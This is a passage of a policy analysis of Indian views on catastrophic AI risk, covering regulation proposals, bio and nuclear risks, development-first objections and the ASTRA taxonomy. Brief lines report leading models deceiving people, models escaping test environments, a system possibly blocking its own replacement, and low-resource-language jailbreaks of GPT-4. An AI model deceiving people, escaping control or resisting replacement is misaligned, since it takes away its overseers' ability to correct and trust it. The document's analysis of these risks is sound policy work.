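The assessment card is more difficult. Somebody has to test each model, and the Safety Institute probably lacks the staff to test everything on the Indian market. The alternative is to rely on the developer's own claims. A rule for all AI would also cover crop-disease apps and spam filters. Because experimenters have observed several leading models deceiving people, a ban on anything capable of deception could shut out products that Indian companies use every day. A card for only the few most capable models would make more sense, particularly as their developers already publish much of what it would contain.

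Indian import rules would also not fully address this threat. Terrorists who no longer had to cross the border would presumably use the model outside India, where those rules do not apply, or download one whose weights are public.

Waslekar and colleagues are more convincing when they argue against complacency. Some Indian commentators say that people will learn to manage AI as they learned to manage fire and nuclear energy. Waslekar and colleagues reply that rich countries still fail to contain huge wildfires, that Chernobyl and Fukushima happened, and that Covid-19 crippled economies despite modern medicine. The world survived all of these disasters, so the examples support a warning about catastrophe much better than one about extinction. But a warning about catastrophe is enough to justify most of the report's recommendations.

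### Ajay Kumar's capability thresholds

Ajay Kumar, who warned in October 2026 that humanity could face extinction within the decade, has worked on both technology and defence in government. He joined the Indian Administrative Service in 1985 and is now a visiting professor at IIT Kanpur, according to the byline on Business Standard's *Ajay Kumar* page. He was defence secretary, the senior civil servant in the defence ministry, from August 2019 to October 2022. Before that, he was an additional secretary at MeitY and ran the National Informatics Centre, the government's computing agency, according to Rai's *From Digital India to AI Nation*. He has also chaired the Union Public Service Commission, which recruits senior civil servants, since at least 30 May 2026, the date of The Week's *Interview/ Dr Ajay Kumar, chairman, Union Public Service Commission*. The commission has no authority over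 AI or defence, so his column is the opinion of a well-connected individual, not a sign of government policy.

In the Business Standard column, Kumar names two dangers. One is superintelligence itself, and here he relies on Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic employee who accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". The other is that two countries, the US and China, will control it. Neither is likely to slow down alone, because the other might pull ahead, but everyone else will suffer if things go wrong.

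Giving more countries the technology would reduce concentration, but it would also let people misuse it or lose control of it in more places. Kumar avoids this problem by asking for more countries to have a say in the rules. He wants India to organise countries outside the American and Chinese camps around shared information, common safeguards and technical verification, and to press the United States and China to accept global principles.

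Within India, Kumar proposes regulating AI by capability thresholds. He observes that the European Union's AI Act depends mainly on how people use a system, so a customer-service assistant counts as fairly low-risk. If that assistant became able to find mistakes in the way a company works and correct them on its own, it could do much more damage even though its official use hadn't changed. Kumar therefore wants regulators to keep reassessing what a system can do, and to require stricter testing and oversight at each threshold.

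Kumar's models are the safety requirements for nuclear material and the biosafety levels that laboratories use for pathogens. A laboratory may handle a harmless bacterium on an open bench but needs sealed rooms and protective suits for Ebola. Similarly, more autonomous AI systems would need more evidence of safety before deployment. Regulators would also have delegated power to act quickly, as aviation authorities do when they discover a fault in an aircraft. Vaishnaw had already written approvingly of "dangerous capability thresholds" in February, so the ministry will probably not find this part of Kumar's programme extreme.

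Capability thresholds would catch the small chemistry program that Waslekar's compute cap misses, but they are harder to apply because a model's abilities are harder to measure than the number of chips used. Biologists usually know how dangerous a pathogen is before they assign it a level, while developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, and tests may miss an ability. Kumar partly anticipates this problem by asking the IndiaAI Mission to fund adversarial testing, model evaluation and interpretability, the study of how models work inside. His proposal is less able to address risks from abroad. A biosafety rule binds the laboratory that holds the pathogen, and the laboratories that hold frontier models are outside India. The government could block the sale of a dangerous model in India, but it couldn't prevent a foreign company from losing control of one overseas.

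Kumar offers little evidence for his predicted date of extinction beyond Coxon's warning and the idea of AI improving itself. But his policy doesn't depend on the date, and thresholds would be worth having even if the danger were twenty years away.

Superintelligence also seems to be a recent interest of his. It appears in the headline or summary of only one of the 20 columns that Business Standard lists for him between April 2025 and November 2026. Earlier in 2026, in The Secretariat's *Are We Shaping AI Or Letting It Shape Us?*, he had named data, talent, institutions and trust as the choices that mattered for India. Five weeks after warning of extinction, he called for focused investment so that India could lead in AI. He evidently sees no contradiction between the warning and the call for investment, and India's AI could grow a great deal without coming close to the systems he fears.

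### Would AI help anyone to attack India with a disease?

Indian specialists are less sure than Waslekar that AI lets terrorists obtain a biological weapon. In *A Framework for Effective Risk Assessment of AI-Biotechnology Convergence*, a brief for the Observer Research Foundation, Ramakrishnan (2024) accepts that misuse could have catastrophic consequences worldwide, but thinks AI "in its current form" is unlikely to bring about biological weapons.

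Lakshmy Ramakrishnan describes two experiments that caused alarm. OpenAI found that its model could find obscure public information, including laboratory protocols and advice on failed experiments, and explain it to a non-expert. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got chatbots to name four pathogens with pandemic potential and identify DNA suppliers that were unlikely to check orders, though a biodefence expert told her that the study was poorly designed. She concludes that chatbots make knowledge easier to get but don't make the laboratory work much easier. That work still requires expensive equipment and skills learned through trial and error. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both ran into technical and organisational problems of this sort when they tried to make biological weapons.

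She also thinks the greatest threats in India come from ethnic nationalists and separatists, who have little motive to start an epidemic because they want political support at home or recognition abroad and would lose both. Waslekar and colleagues worry instead about foreign-sponsored groups, which have much less reason to care what people in Delhi think of them. But even a sponsor in a neighbouring country might hesitate, since an infection that spread through Punjab would also cross the border.

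The technical half of Ramakrishnan's case is now dated. In *Observer Research Foundation's The case for a resounding framework for AI-biotech convergence (2025)*, published that May, she still wrote that language models "only slightly lower the barriers". Later that year, several companies could no longer rule out that their models gave novices real help. Her points about motive and hands-on skill have dated less.

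Ramakrishnan also argues that sounding the alarm can backfire. American intelligence found that al-Qaeda became interested in biological weapons partly because American officials kept insisting that such weapons were cheap and easy to make. She therefore wants the government to publicise how difficult they are to make. By that reasoning, a foreword by a former deputy national security adviser that describes AI models with a "propensity to synthesise chemical and biological weapons" could do some harm, however well intended. But publicising the difficulty will only dissuade people for as long as the weapons really are difficult to make.

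Ramakrishnan still recommends action on the misuse of AI in biology, which she describes as falling into a "policy vacuum" in India. The country has biosafety rules but no comprehensive framework for biological attack. She wants experts to play the role of attackers to find out what current tools can do in Indian conditions, and suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen both orders and customers.

Sarawagi and Namdeo (2026), researchers at the Indian Institute of Science, make similar recommendations for a different reason in *Navigating AI Bio-risk Frontier*, published in MP-IDSA's magazine on chemical and biological weapons. Besides deliberate attacks, they fear accidents, such as an enthusiast working in a kitchen who follows a chatbot's confident but wrong instructions and releases something harmful. They find that Indian law covers very little of this. The data protection act applies to genomic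 data but not to the tools that design new molecules, and the medical research council's guidelines on AI cover little beyond healthcare. They want biosecurity specialists on the committee that advises on AI policy, and they want India to be able to evaluate models for biological threats.

Screening DNA orders may be the most practical idea in the debate, because it doesn't require cooperation from OpenAI or DeepSeek. An Indian supplier could refuse a suspicious order whichever model helped design it. The check would fail if the buyer ordered from a careless supplier abroad, which is why both papers point to the international screening schemes.

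### AI in nuclear command

AI could also contribute to a nuclear war without any terrorist and without superintelligence. Sethi (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, sets out how this might happen. Manpreet Sethi works on nuclear security at the Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies in New Delhi. Deterrence, she explains, depends on each side knowing that the other could still retaliate after being hit, and she sees four ways in which AI might weaken that confidence:

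- AI can combine data from many sensors and so help to find mobile missiles and perhaps submarines. A country that fears losing them may keep its weapons on high alert.
- Cyberattacks could disrupt the systems through which leaders control nuclear weapons, and a deepfake of a leader making a nuclear threat could inflame a crisis.
- Faster analysis and targeting leave less time for diplomacy. Sethi recalls that Kennedy chose a naval blockade in the Cuban missile crisis because it gave both sides time.
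- A government may be tempted to strike early simply because it believes its rival's AI is far ahead, whether or not that is true.

No attacker could be certain of destroying every weapon, and she thinks this keeps the foundation of deterrence intact. Her argument still applies with particular force to India, because India promises not to use nuclear weapons first and its deterrent therefore depends on surviving an attack. In the Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), Sameer Patil and Rahul Rawat also cite the four-day crisis with Pakistan in 2025 and the clash with China in 2020 as strains on deterrence. They see little sign that India will automate its own nuclear command soon, but India could not prevent a mistake by a neighbour's system.

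Sethi's remedies are fairly modest. She would physically separate the launch command from early-warning and decision-support systems, keep autonomous weapons out of nuclear delivery, and prohibit cyberattacks on nuclear command. She admits that nobody could verify compliance, but a country could adopt these measures on its own and still reduce the danger.

Indian officials accept the risk from AI more plainly on nuclear weapons than on any other part of the subject, but they have declined to endorse international commitments on it. Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 24 February 2026 that "the decision to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans" (Ballawar, 2026, *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*). Yet in December 2025 India had abstained on a UN resolution that asked states to adopt and publish policies on that principle.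 The resolution passed by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions. Nichole Ballawar, who used to work in the external affairs ministry's policy planning division, attributes the abstention to India's dislike of norms that take too little account of nuclear states outside the NPT. Misri also worried that too much talk of risk could stigmatise a technology that developing countries need. India has not joined the declarations of the international summits on responsible military AI either, according to SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute.

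### Leverage without a laboratory

Proposals to control foreign models all assume that India can influence companies it doesn't govern. Waslekar and colleagues argue that India's 900 million customers give it the power to demand safe products, as Brazil did when it stopped Meta from training AI on its citizens' data. Their main Indian example is the 2023 decision to require licences for imported laptops, tablets and servers, after which Apple, Dell and Lenovo are supposed to have sped up local assembly. The example is weaker than it sounds, because India postponed the licences within days and then replaced them with a lighter registration system. Even with more resolve, India could not rely on market power alone. A company may change a product to keep its Indian customers, but an AI system could escape control inside a laboratory before there is any product to sell.

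*Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) makes a broader, academic case for Indian influence. It argues against the assumption that only the United States, China and Europe matter to the governance of catastrophic risk, and India is one of its leading examples. The paper treats it as plausible that AI more capable than the best humans could cause a global catastrophe, and examines where countries of the Global South might affect the outcome. Abungu, Malonza and Adan are associated with the ILINA Program and are not part of India's strategic community.

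Companies might train such systems on computers in these countries. India had built 18 supercomputers under a national programme by 2023, but its publicly funded capacity is now far too small for frontier training, so foreign-owned data centres matter more. American cloud companies are investing heavily in India. If the government supplies them with land and power, it could insist on being told about very large training runs. It would have to ask early, since a company can choose another country more easily before it builds than afterwards.

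Abungu and colleagues also point to the people who rate a model's answers during training, many of whom could work in countries like India. This gives the host government some influence, but not much, because companies can move or automate the work.

Their argument about open models has become stronger since 2023, because an Indian company has shown how little it may cost to train such a model further. Waslekar and colleagues report that Fractal, a Mumbai firm, adapted a small model derived from DeepSeek's for about $499 and got excellent results in contest mathematics. Fractal's purpose was harmless, but someone else could use the same method to remove a model's safeguards. If that happened in India, Indian police and courts would have to deal with it, so the government has a responsibility whatever the great powers agree.

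Developing countries influenced the climate negotiations by arguing that a low-carbon transition would hold back growth, and patent rules by arguing that public health should come first. Abungu and colleagues' remaining claim is that these countries could influence AI rules in the same way, though not necessarily for the better. They worry about what would happen if these countries came to regard highly capable AI as essential to their development. The Delhi summit supports both the claim and the worry. India gathered more endorsements than any previous host, for a text about access to AI that did not contain the word "safety".

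### How many Indians hold this view

Very few prominent Indians make the full argument in public, and several of those who do work together. NatStrat published Waslekar's essay and hosts the later report. Its convenor, Pankaj Saran, said in his opening address at the launch that today's choices on AI would "determine our existence as human race". Kumar makes the argument independently in his column, as does Chinmay Pandya, a university pro vice-chancellor, though less strongly. At the Delhi summit, Pandya repeated Geoffrey Hinton's warning of an existential threat, The Tribune's *Final invention Chinmay Pandya calls for responsible AI development* (2026) reports.

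Most scientists the report's researcher interviewed at IIT Madras were not persuaded. Srinivasa Chakravarthy, who heads its computational neuroscience laboratory, compared AI with nuclear energy, an existential threat that is still there. "But we are still there, too!" he said. He thought safety depended mostly on the culture of the people using the technology. To their credit, Waslekar and colleagues printed such views at length, and they concede that existential risk is not a central theme in Indian policy or public debate.

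Members of Parliament often ask about AI, but rarely about catastrophic risk. *Indian MPs are also curious about AI*, from CeRAI at IIT Madras, counted roughly 80 to 100 questions on AI in the winter session of 2024, mainly about jobs, skills, the use of AI in different sectors, the planned safety institute, and harms such as deepfakes and loss of privacy. In March 2025 a member of the upper house moved a resolution for a Council for Future Affairs to drive innovation, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Resolution regarding establishing a Council for Future Affairs (CFA)* (2025). Harsh Vardhan Shringla, a ruling-party member and former foreign secretary, did call for a new global structure to regulate AI, but his reasons were lost jobs and social unrest, according to Rediff's *AI Regulation*.

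The armed forces' views are harder to determine because serving officers seldom write about policy under their own names. Air Marshal Sujeet Dharkar, a former vice chief of the Air Force, spoke at the launch in January, but mainly about how India could build up its AI capability under central oversight. V. K. Saraswat, a member of the government think tank NITI Aayog, came closer to discussing catastrophic risk when he warned that AI was leaving less time for military decisions and called human control an ethical and strategic issue. The Strategic Foresight Group believes the launch, held more than two years after the Bletchley summit, was probably the first time that senior Indian policymakers had gathered to discuss the security risks of increasingly autonomous AI.

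A few offices decide security policy, so the small number of people who hold this view may matter less than their access to those offices. Joshi's board advises the National Security Council, which Waslekar most wants to reach. But when Joshi closed the event, he urged his audience to learn from the cost-effective and responsible innovation of India's space programme, and the published account records no commitment from him on assessment cards or hourly monitoring.

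## The view that catastrophic risk is a Western priority that sidelines development

Most Indian writing on AI policy starts from development: what AI can do for farmers, patients, pupils and courts, and how India can get enough of it. From there, catastrophic risk often looks like a subject that rich countries chose. People who object to it on these grounds may be making any of three claims:

- Extreme risks are too speculative to act on.
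- The risks may be real, but they are for the countries that build frontier AI to solve.
- Attention to extreme risks takes money and diplomatic time away from present harms and from access to AI.

A person can believe any of these claims without the others. Someone may think an engineered epidemic quite likely and still object to India paying to prevent it, while a person who considers superintelligence a fantasy may not mind foreigners spending their own money guarding against it. The claims also need different evidence, since tests of what models can do bear on whether the risks are speculative, but only budgets and negotiating records can show whether attention to those risks has left India worse off.

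### Ravindran's doubts

Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, who chaired the committee behind the government's AI guidelines, is probably the best-placed Indian to call extreme risks speculative. He told Warrier in September 2026 that there was no "clean path from AI development to human extermination". He added that it was "fear-mongering" to say that AI had only scary outcomes, and that scientists who advise the United Nations should stick to the evidence (*AI Can Disrupt Jobs, Not Doom Humanity*, 2026).

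He had given fuller reasons nine months earlier, in an interview with Warrier (2025), *TCS Hiring 2 Bus Loads Of Kids Every Year Won't Happen*. He doubted that current methods were the best way to reach superintelligence, and thought companies talked about it partly to raise money. He said AI had long been better than people at chess, but its progress was uneven, and he was not convinced that it would match human intelligence in every area even decades from now. He also thought that most useful applications did not need more powerful AI. He estimated that AI already had 95 per cent of the capability needed to help every student in India, and said the remaining work was engineering and "last-mile connectivity".

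The point about students is a good reason to spend on deployment, whatever one thinks of superintelligence. The forecast now looks weaker, because AI improved very quickly in 2026. Misuse also doesn't depend on all-round intelligence, since a model that was excellent at biology but poor at politics could still help someone make a pathogen.

When Warrier asked about losing control of AI, Ravindran said that nobody would let an automated system decide whether to press the nuclear button. He said that giving any automated system full power risks something catastrophic, and that the risk is higher with AI. He seems to think people can avoid losing control by choosing not to hand it over. Those who worry most about loss of control think it could happen without anyone choosing to give up control, and nobody chose to release the models that escaped their test environments in 2026.

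His biggest fear is that people will "rush to deploy it before AI is ready", which is in tension with India's policy of deploying AI quickly. On this point he is closer to those who warn of catastrophe than to those enthusiastic about AI applications.

### The Astra taxonomy

*ASTRA* (2026), by Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, is the most careful Indian attempt to set catastrophic risk aside. It classifies the risks of AI in India's digital public goods, the shared software for identity, payments, schooling and other services. Most of the team work at Ashoka University, a private university near Delhi. The EkStep Foundation funded the work and supplied one of the researchers. BQ Prime's *Nandan Nilekani Says India To Be AI Use-Case Capital Of World* describes the foundation as Nilekani's not-for-profit.

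The team define risk as the likelihood of a bad outcome multiplied by its severity. They say the likelihood of AI failures is often impossible to estimate, because these can be "black swan events" with no useful history, but severity "can, and must, be rigorously assessed". They consider only harms that come from flaws in a system's design, and their rule of thumb is to ask whether a new version of the AI could conceivably reduce the harm. Caste discrimination by a lending model counts, since better training data could fix it, and so do malicious deepfakes, since the software should have had better safeguards. The deliberate use of an autonomous weapon in war does not count, because the weapon is doing what its designers intended.

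They built the classification from cases upwards, in seven steps:

1. They collected research and news reports on AI safety, mainly from India.
2. They picked the fields in which risks came up most often.
3. They listed the documented cases in each field.
4. They agreed, over several rounds of discussion, which cases came from design flaws.
5. They grouped similar cases into narrow classes, and the classes into broad categories.
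6. They worked out what to record about each risk's cause: when it arises, who is responsible, and whether anyone intends the harm.
7. They merged the results from the separate fields into one list.

This version concentrates on education and lending, with agriculture, healthcare and others to follow. The result is 37 classes of risk, more than half of which involve bias, toxic content or incorrect output. The examples give a better idea of it than the category names:

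| Category | An example from Aggarwal and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Bias and exclusion | Credit models trained on upper-caste, urban borrowers repeat caste exclusion in loan decisions |
| Toxicity | Debt-collection chatbots send threats and shaming messages to vulnerable borrowers |
| Incorrect output | A bank's chatbot invents loan terms, and customers pay the penalties |
| Situational awareness | State-issued tablets run a version of Android too old for the AI learning app |
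| Security and privacy | Fraudsters probe a loan model until they find that it favours one email provider |
| Overreliance | Lawyers lose their skills by leaving legal reasoning to a chatbot |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | Bengaluru artists get fewer projects, and offers to train the AI that competes with them |
| Dangerous capabilities | A model gives non-experts step-by-step instructions for harmful biological compounds |
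| Lack of interpretability | Job applicants receive automatic rejections that nobody can explain |

Aggarwal and colleagues' entry on tablets is far removed from the debate at Bletchley. They use "situational awareness" when discussing software whose designers assumed fast internet and new devices. In most AI safety research, the term means a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it.

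Their list fills a gap, because foreign taxonomies leave out caste and its effect on privacy. Many Indians use initials to conceal their caste, and a system that handles names carelessly can expose it. The team also wants to count missed benefits as a kind of risk. If an AI tool for agriculture helps large farms but not smallholders with poor internet connections, they consider that a failure even though the software has injured nobody. This is perhaps the best argument for putting development first, because it means that delaying AI's benefits also harms people.

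Aggarwal and colleagues exclude "existential or catastrophic risks that remain speculative in India's current deployment landscape". They name six, all of which they say deserve serious inquiry: AI that improves itself and escapes oversight, AI that single-mindedly pursues a badly specified goal, the collapse of shared facts as synthetic media spreads, a slow decline in human thinking, job losses across the economy, and foreign control of data and computing. People who call catastrophic risk a Western priority often raise the last two themselves, so the team did not simply exclude foreign concerns.

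The line between included and excluded risks is inconsistent. Unemployment and concentrated computing power are on the excluded list but also appear among the 37 classes. The table also includes the biological example, although this is one of the main catastrophic risks that governments discussed at Bletchley and Seoul. In effect, the taxonomy includes misuse and leaves out loss of control.

### Whether today's record is a good guide

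The exclusion is reasonable for the taxonomy's purpose. Someone checking a school app for faults needs to know about problems such as old tablets and wrong answers, and a chapter on superintelligence would not help.

The exclusion would be a poor rule for national policy. The team studied AI in Indian public services, but a terrorist would more likely use a foreign model unconnected to those services. Research on lending software would not reveal that danger. The team also defines risk in a way that gives severity as much weight as likelihood, which counts against the exclusion. Loss of control would meet their test for a safety risk, because a better version of the system might prevent it, although the faulty version might block its own replacement.

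They also don't hold ordinary risks to the same standard, since some of their examples read like hypothetical scenarios. In one, a foreign-backed hacking group poses as a data vendor and slowly corrupts the records used to train a lender's AI. In another, a credit model lowers a woman's score because her spending resembles that of pregnant customers. Both are plausible and belong on the list, so a risk shouldn't be left off just because it is hypothetical.

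This kind of reasoning has harmed India before. The country had no tsunami warning centre in December 2004, when the Indian Ocean tsunami killed more than 10,000 people there, and it opened one in 2007. Tsunamis were rare on Indian coasts, but geologists already knew that the fault off Sumatra produced huge earthquakes. A government can't prepare for every unprecedented disaster, so it needs evidence beyond its own history to decide which ones to prepare for. AI developers' tests provide some evidence about the risk of biological misuse, but the evidence for extinction risk is much thinner, so the objection that it is speculative is stronger.

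### Leaving the frontier to others

Few Indians say outright that frontier risks are other people's problem. The idea usually follows from a view about where India should compete. Nandan Nilekani told a policy forum in Delhi on 6 August 2026 that "the Western focus" was on larger models, more chips and more data centres, according to IANS's *India poised to lead next phase of AI revolution* (2026). He expects these to become cheap commodities, while the value shifts to applications in areas like farming, health and education, especially ones that people can use by speaking their own language. Business Today (2026) reported that at the Delhi summit in February he called spreading technology through a whole population "both an art and a science", which he said India had learned from its identity and payment systems.

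Nilekani was talking about economics, and it would be unfair to read him as dismissing catastrophic risk. Even if frontier models are a commodity that India buys, their safety need not be left to the supplier, because India already regulates other dangerous imports. Its aviation regulator, for example, decides which imported airliners may fly.

Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, is more pessimistic. In February 2026 he advised programmers, himself included, to prepare for life after AI, and said the dystopian outcome would be centralised control by owners who use AI to extract rent (Business Today's *I include myself*, 2026). In May he called AI an investment bubble, though he accepted that the technology was real (Business Today's *AI is the biggest investment bubble yet*, 2026). He has also told TelecomTalk that India must build domestic technology and that expensive and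 restricted GPUs are a risk. Zoho has been working on small models for specific tasks, including one with 70 million parameters.

Vivek Raghavan of Sarvam wants India to build large models, which Nilekani thinks is unnecessary. Raghavan's warning about technological colonisation is similar to Vembu's. Both founders fear outcomes that depend on who owns AI and could happen even if the technology worked perfectly.

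The best case for leaving frontier safety to others comes from climate diplomacy. Developing countries established the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all countries share a problem but those that did most to cause it and can best afford to act must do more. Vijayakumar (2024), in *AI Ethics for the Global South*, suggests that developing countries should draw on such negotiations when they discuss AI. By the same principle, American and Chinese developers and their governments should pay for most of the work on frontier safety, which seems fair. But India stayed engaged on climate change, using the principle to demand deeper emissions cuts and more money from rich countries. An Indian government that took the same approach to AI would talk about catastrophic risk more than it does now.

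### The argument over a safety institute

Before India announced its AI Safety Institute, the people involved disagreed about whether the country should have one. Rudra Chaudhuri, then director of Carnegie India, described two camps after talking to people in government, industry and civil society (Chaudhuri 2024, *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*).

Supporters thought an institute on India's terms would encourage other developing countries to set up their own, which would keep rich countries from writing global standards alone. It could also test AI systems, which requires skills the government often lacks. Sceptics in industry and government feared another bureaucracy in a field already crowded with ministries. They also asked whether India was considering an institute only because "the 'West' wants it".

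As Chaudhuri describes them, the two camps disagreed about red tape and influence, but neither disputed that AI could cause a catastrophe. The question about the West is understandable, since Britain and the United States had set up the first institutes, but it is a weak objection by itself, because a testing laboratory would be just as useful to India wherever the idea came from.

Chaudhuri proposed a place that "does not even need to be called an institute", based at a university or an incubator. Technologists from Kenya and Nauru would work there beside Germans and Americans on farming, water and health, using cheap computing and open models adapted to local data. He says it would also meet the safety needs set out at Bletchley while staying clear of regulation, but he doesn't explain how, and most of what he describes is a development laboratory. The institute that India eventually designed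 is closer to a safety body, but it has no power to punish anyone, which should have reassured the sceptics.

He also reports a view closer to the complaint that catastrophic risk draws attention away from development. People involved in negotiations at the Global Partnership on AI, a 29-member group that India chaired from late 2022, told him that access to computing was at least as important as safety and risk. They saw safety and risk as the main interest of countries like Britain and the United States.

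### Development as an organising principle

In their essays on the Delhi summit, Singh and colleagues argue that it established the spread of AI and its results for development as "legitimate organizing principles for global AI cooperation", rather than matters to take up once safety questions are settled. A system that works badly in Marathi or needs a fast connection is useless to many people, however safe it is. Singh and colleagues add that rules can do harm by locking in the existing concentration of technology. Carnegie India was a partner in one of the summit's working groups, so its scholars were assessing an event they had helped to prepare.

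*India's opportunity as a Rule-Shaper on Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in the foreign-policy magazine India's World, criticises Bletchley more strongly. It says the 2023 declaration put "the prevention of catastrophic risks over mass deployment", and proposes an Indian middle path between narrow safety rules and state control. That criticism fairly describes the summit's agenda, but the signatories did not ask any country to deploy less AI.

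Vijayakumar's paper for RIS, the External Affairs ministry's economic institute, is the fullest account of development-centred governance. She groups the Global South's concerns under four headings:

- *Extractivism* is the taking of data, minerals and cheap labour from poor countries for the benefit of rich ones.
- *Exclusion* covers unemployment, discrimination and the gap between those who have the skills to use AI and those who don't.
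- *Ethnocentrism* is the spread of one culture's values through AI systems and the rules for them.
- *Enforcement* is the problem that voluntary principles give poor countries no way to hold large companies to account.

She fears that without voices from the Global South "the issues relevant to the Global North" will get too much attention. But the Northern issues she names are privacy and trustworthy systems in sectors such as healthcare. Her subject is AI ethics, and she mentions superintelligence only in passing, so the paper is poor evidence that catastrophic risk in particular has crowded out development.

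She wants India to build support for a binding agreement with compliance standards for "safe and responsible AI", a tougher remedy than one might expect from an institute so close to the government. Sixteen months later, India hosted a summit whose declaration was entirely voluntary. A voluntary agreement gives India little power over how companies handle discrimination or dangerous capabilities, both of which an enforceable one could cover.

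### What India has spent and negotiated

No public spending figures support the idea that catastrophic risk has taken money from development in India. When the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, the budget gave Rs 20.46 crore to "Safe and Trusted AI", or about 0.2 per cent of the total. Computing got Rs 4,563 crore and the development of applications Rs 689 crore. Moving the whole safety budget to applications would have increased their funding by only 3 per cent. Most of the safety projects that the government has described deal with present harms such as bias and privacy. The security agencies may spend something on AI-enabled attacks in secret.

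Indian diplomats have also pursued access. According to Vijayakumar, only four members of the Global Partnership on AI came from the Global South, and India proposed to expand the group to 44 members and then to 65. India also joined Japan in opposing a plan to place the partnership under the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. It has signed agreements to share its digital public infrastructure with Armenia, Sierra Leone, Colombia and several other countries.

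India set the agenda itself at the Delhi summit, and only one of the seven working groups dealt with safety. The summit also produced the Global AI Impact Commons, which Singh and colleagues describe as a catalogue of AI projects with measurable benefits. One entry is Adalat AI, a system for Indian courtrooms that courts in Africa are now trying out. India also announced a target of 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026. By comparison, its work on catastrophic risk consisted of signing two texts and taking part in the international scientific report.

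The complaint is stronger when it is about particular meetings. The Bletchley summit lasted two days, and a minister who spent them discussing frontier risk wasn't negotiating for chips. American export controls may be a stronger example, because the US government justifies them partly on security grounds and they restrict what India can buy. But they result from how another government responds to risk, and India would face them even if its own officials never mentioned AI risk.

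The push for development, rather than concern about rogue AI, has led governments to neglect some present harms. Singh and colleagues point out that most of India's data centres are in five of its most water-stressed urban areas, and that India has no national policy on building and running them. The rules on environmental impact assessment don't explicitly cover data centres, and the official guidelines on energy efficiency are only advisory. Several states competing for investment offer data centres cheap land and power.

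### Shared tools and scarce people

The claim that work on catastrophic risk competes with development is strongest when applied to specialists' time. India has few people who can test an advanced model and explain the results to a minister. One of them, Ravindran, already runs a department and two research centres. Any time someone like him spends on biological misuse is unavailable for work on lending software.

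Much of the work would serve both purposes, though. An evaluation team needs engineers, secure computers and access to the model whether it is testing for caste bias or for willingness to help with explosives. The test questions are different, and those about weapons have to stay secret, but the government would not need two institutes. One of the Carnegie essays suggests an international body like CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, to audit AI models for countries that can't afford to do it themselves. Such a body could check both how well a model understands Tamil and whether it will explain how to culture a virus.

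Testing in Indian languages is the best example of the overlap. In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach of Brown University translated harmful requests into less common languages, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and found that GPT-4's safeguards usually failed. The method worked much less well in Hindi and Bengali, for which developers have more data, but India has hundreds of smaller languages. The companies that signed the New Delhi commitments have already promised better evaluation in under-represented languages. If India asked them to include refusals of dangerous requests, this commitment to inclusion would also provide a test for catastrophic misuse.

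Incident reporting overlaps less, because a database of past harms helps prevent catastrophe only if it includes near misses, which companies are reluctant to report. Singh and colleagues want the Impact Commons to include "failure stories", accounts of projects that did not work or harmed users. These would be more useful to schools and clinics than to people worried about frontier models.

### What the public thinks

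Indian voters give politicians little reason to talk about catastrophe. In a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, published in October 2025, about half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. A much smaller share of Indians felt this way. In India, 89 per cent of adults trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44 per cent in the United States.

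These figures fit the view that worry about AI is more Western than Indian, but they are weak evidence of how Indians see extreme risks, because Pew asked about AI in daily life. A person may welcome a translation app and still fear an AI-designed disease. Only 14 per cent of Indians had heard a lot about AI, compared with nearly half of Americans. Because the subject is new to most Indians, their opinion could change quickly after one bad incident. Their high trust in government would then add to the pressure on it, because they would expect it to have prepared.

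### Who would suffer most

The usual reply to the development argument is that a catastrophe would hit poorer countries hardest. This can't be true of extinction, which would kill everyone, but it is much more convincing for an epidemic. The World Health Organization estimated that India had 4.7 million more deaths than normal in the first two years of Covid-19, about ten times the official count of Covid deaths, though the government rejected the figure. India's enormous vaccine industry gives it a great advantage over most developing countries. But vaccines take months to produce, and a labourer who shares one room with his family and is paid by the day can't isolate himself while he waits.

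One of the Carnegie essays repeats a warning that countries like India could suffer the harms of AI and get few of the benefits, while facing adversaries armed with frontier systems. This is a serious objection to leaving catastrophic risk to the countries with AI laboratories, because those countries will protect themselves first. Indians who want AI to serve the poor have a particular interest in preventing disasters, since the poor are the last to recover from them.

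Development also gives India more to lose. Nilekani told the Delhi summit that India's instant-payment system handles 20 billion transactions a month and that 1.4 billion people are enrolled in its identity system. Many of them receive welfare payments through these systems. An AI-assisted attack that shut both down for a few weeks would do most harm to people with no savings, the same people the applications are supposed to help.

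## What Indian writers conclude from the nuclear nonproliferation regime

The nuclear comparison entered the AI debate from abroad. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, and Sam Altman suggested a version of the commission that regulates American nuclear plants (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). Academics have also looked to nuclear history for lessons about AI, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 of their works.

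Such proposals probably sound prudent to British or Japanese readers. Older Indian strategists have reason to be warier, because nuclear rules restricted India for much of their careers. They disagree about what that experience should teach India about AI.

### From the cut-off date to the waiver

The NPT's cut-off date for recognised nuclear-weapon states, 1 January 1967, is almost impossible to move. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs the votes of a majority of members, including all five recognised nuclear-weapon states, so any one of the five can keep out a sixth. India had wanted a different bargain, and in 1965 it co-sponsored UN General Assembly Resolution 2028, which called for "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. The treaty that followed has no means of checking whether the five keep their promise to negotiate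 disarmament.

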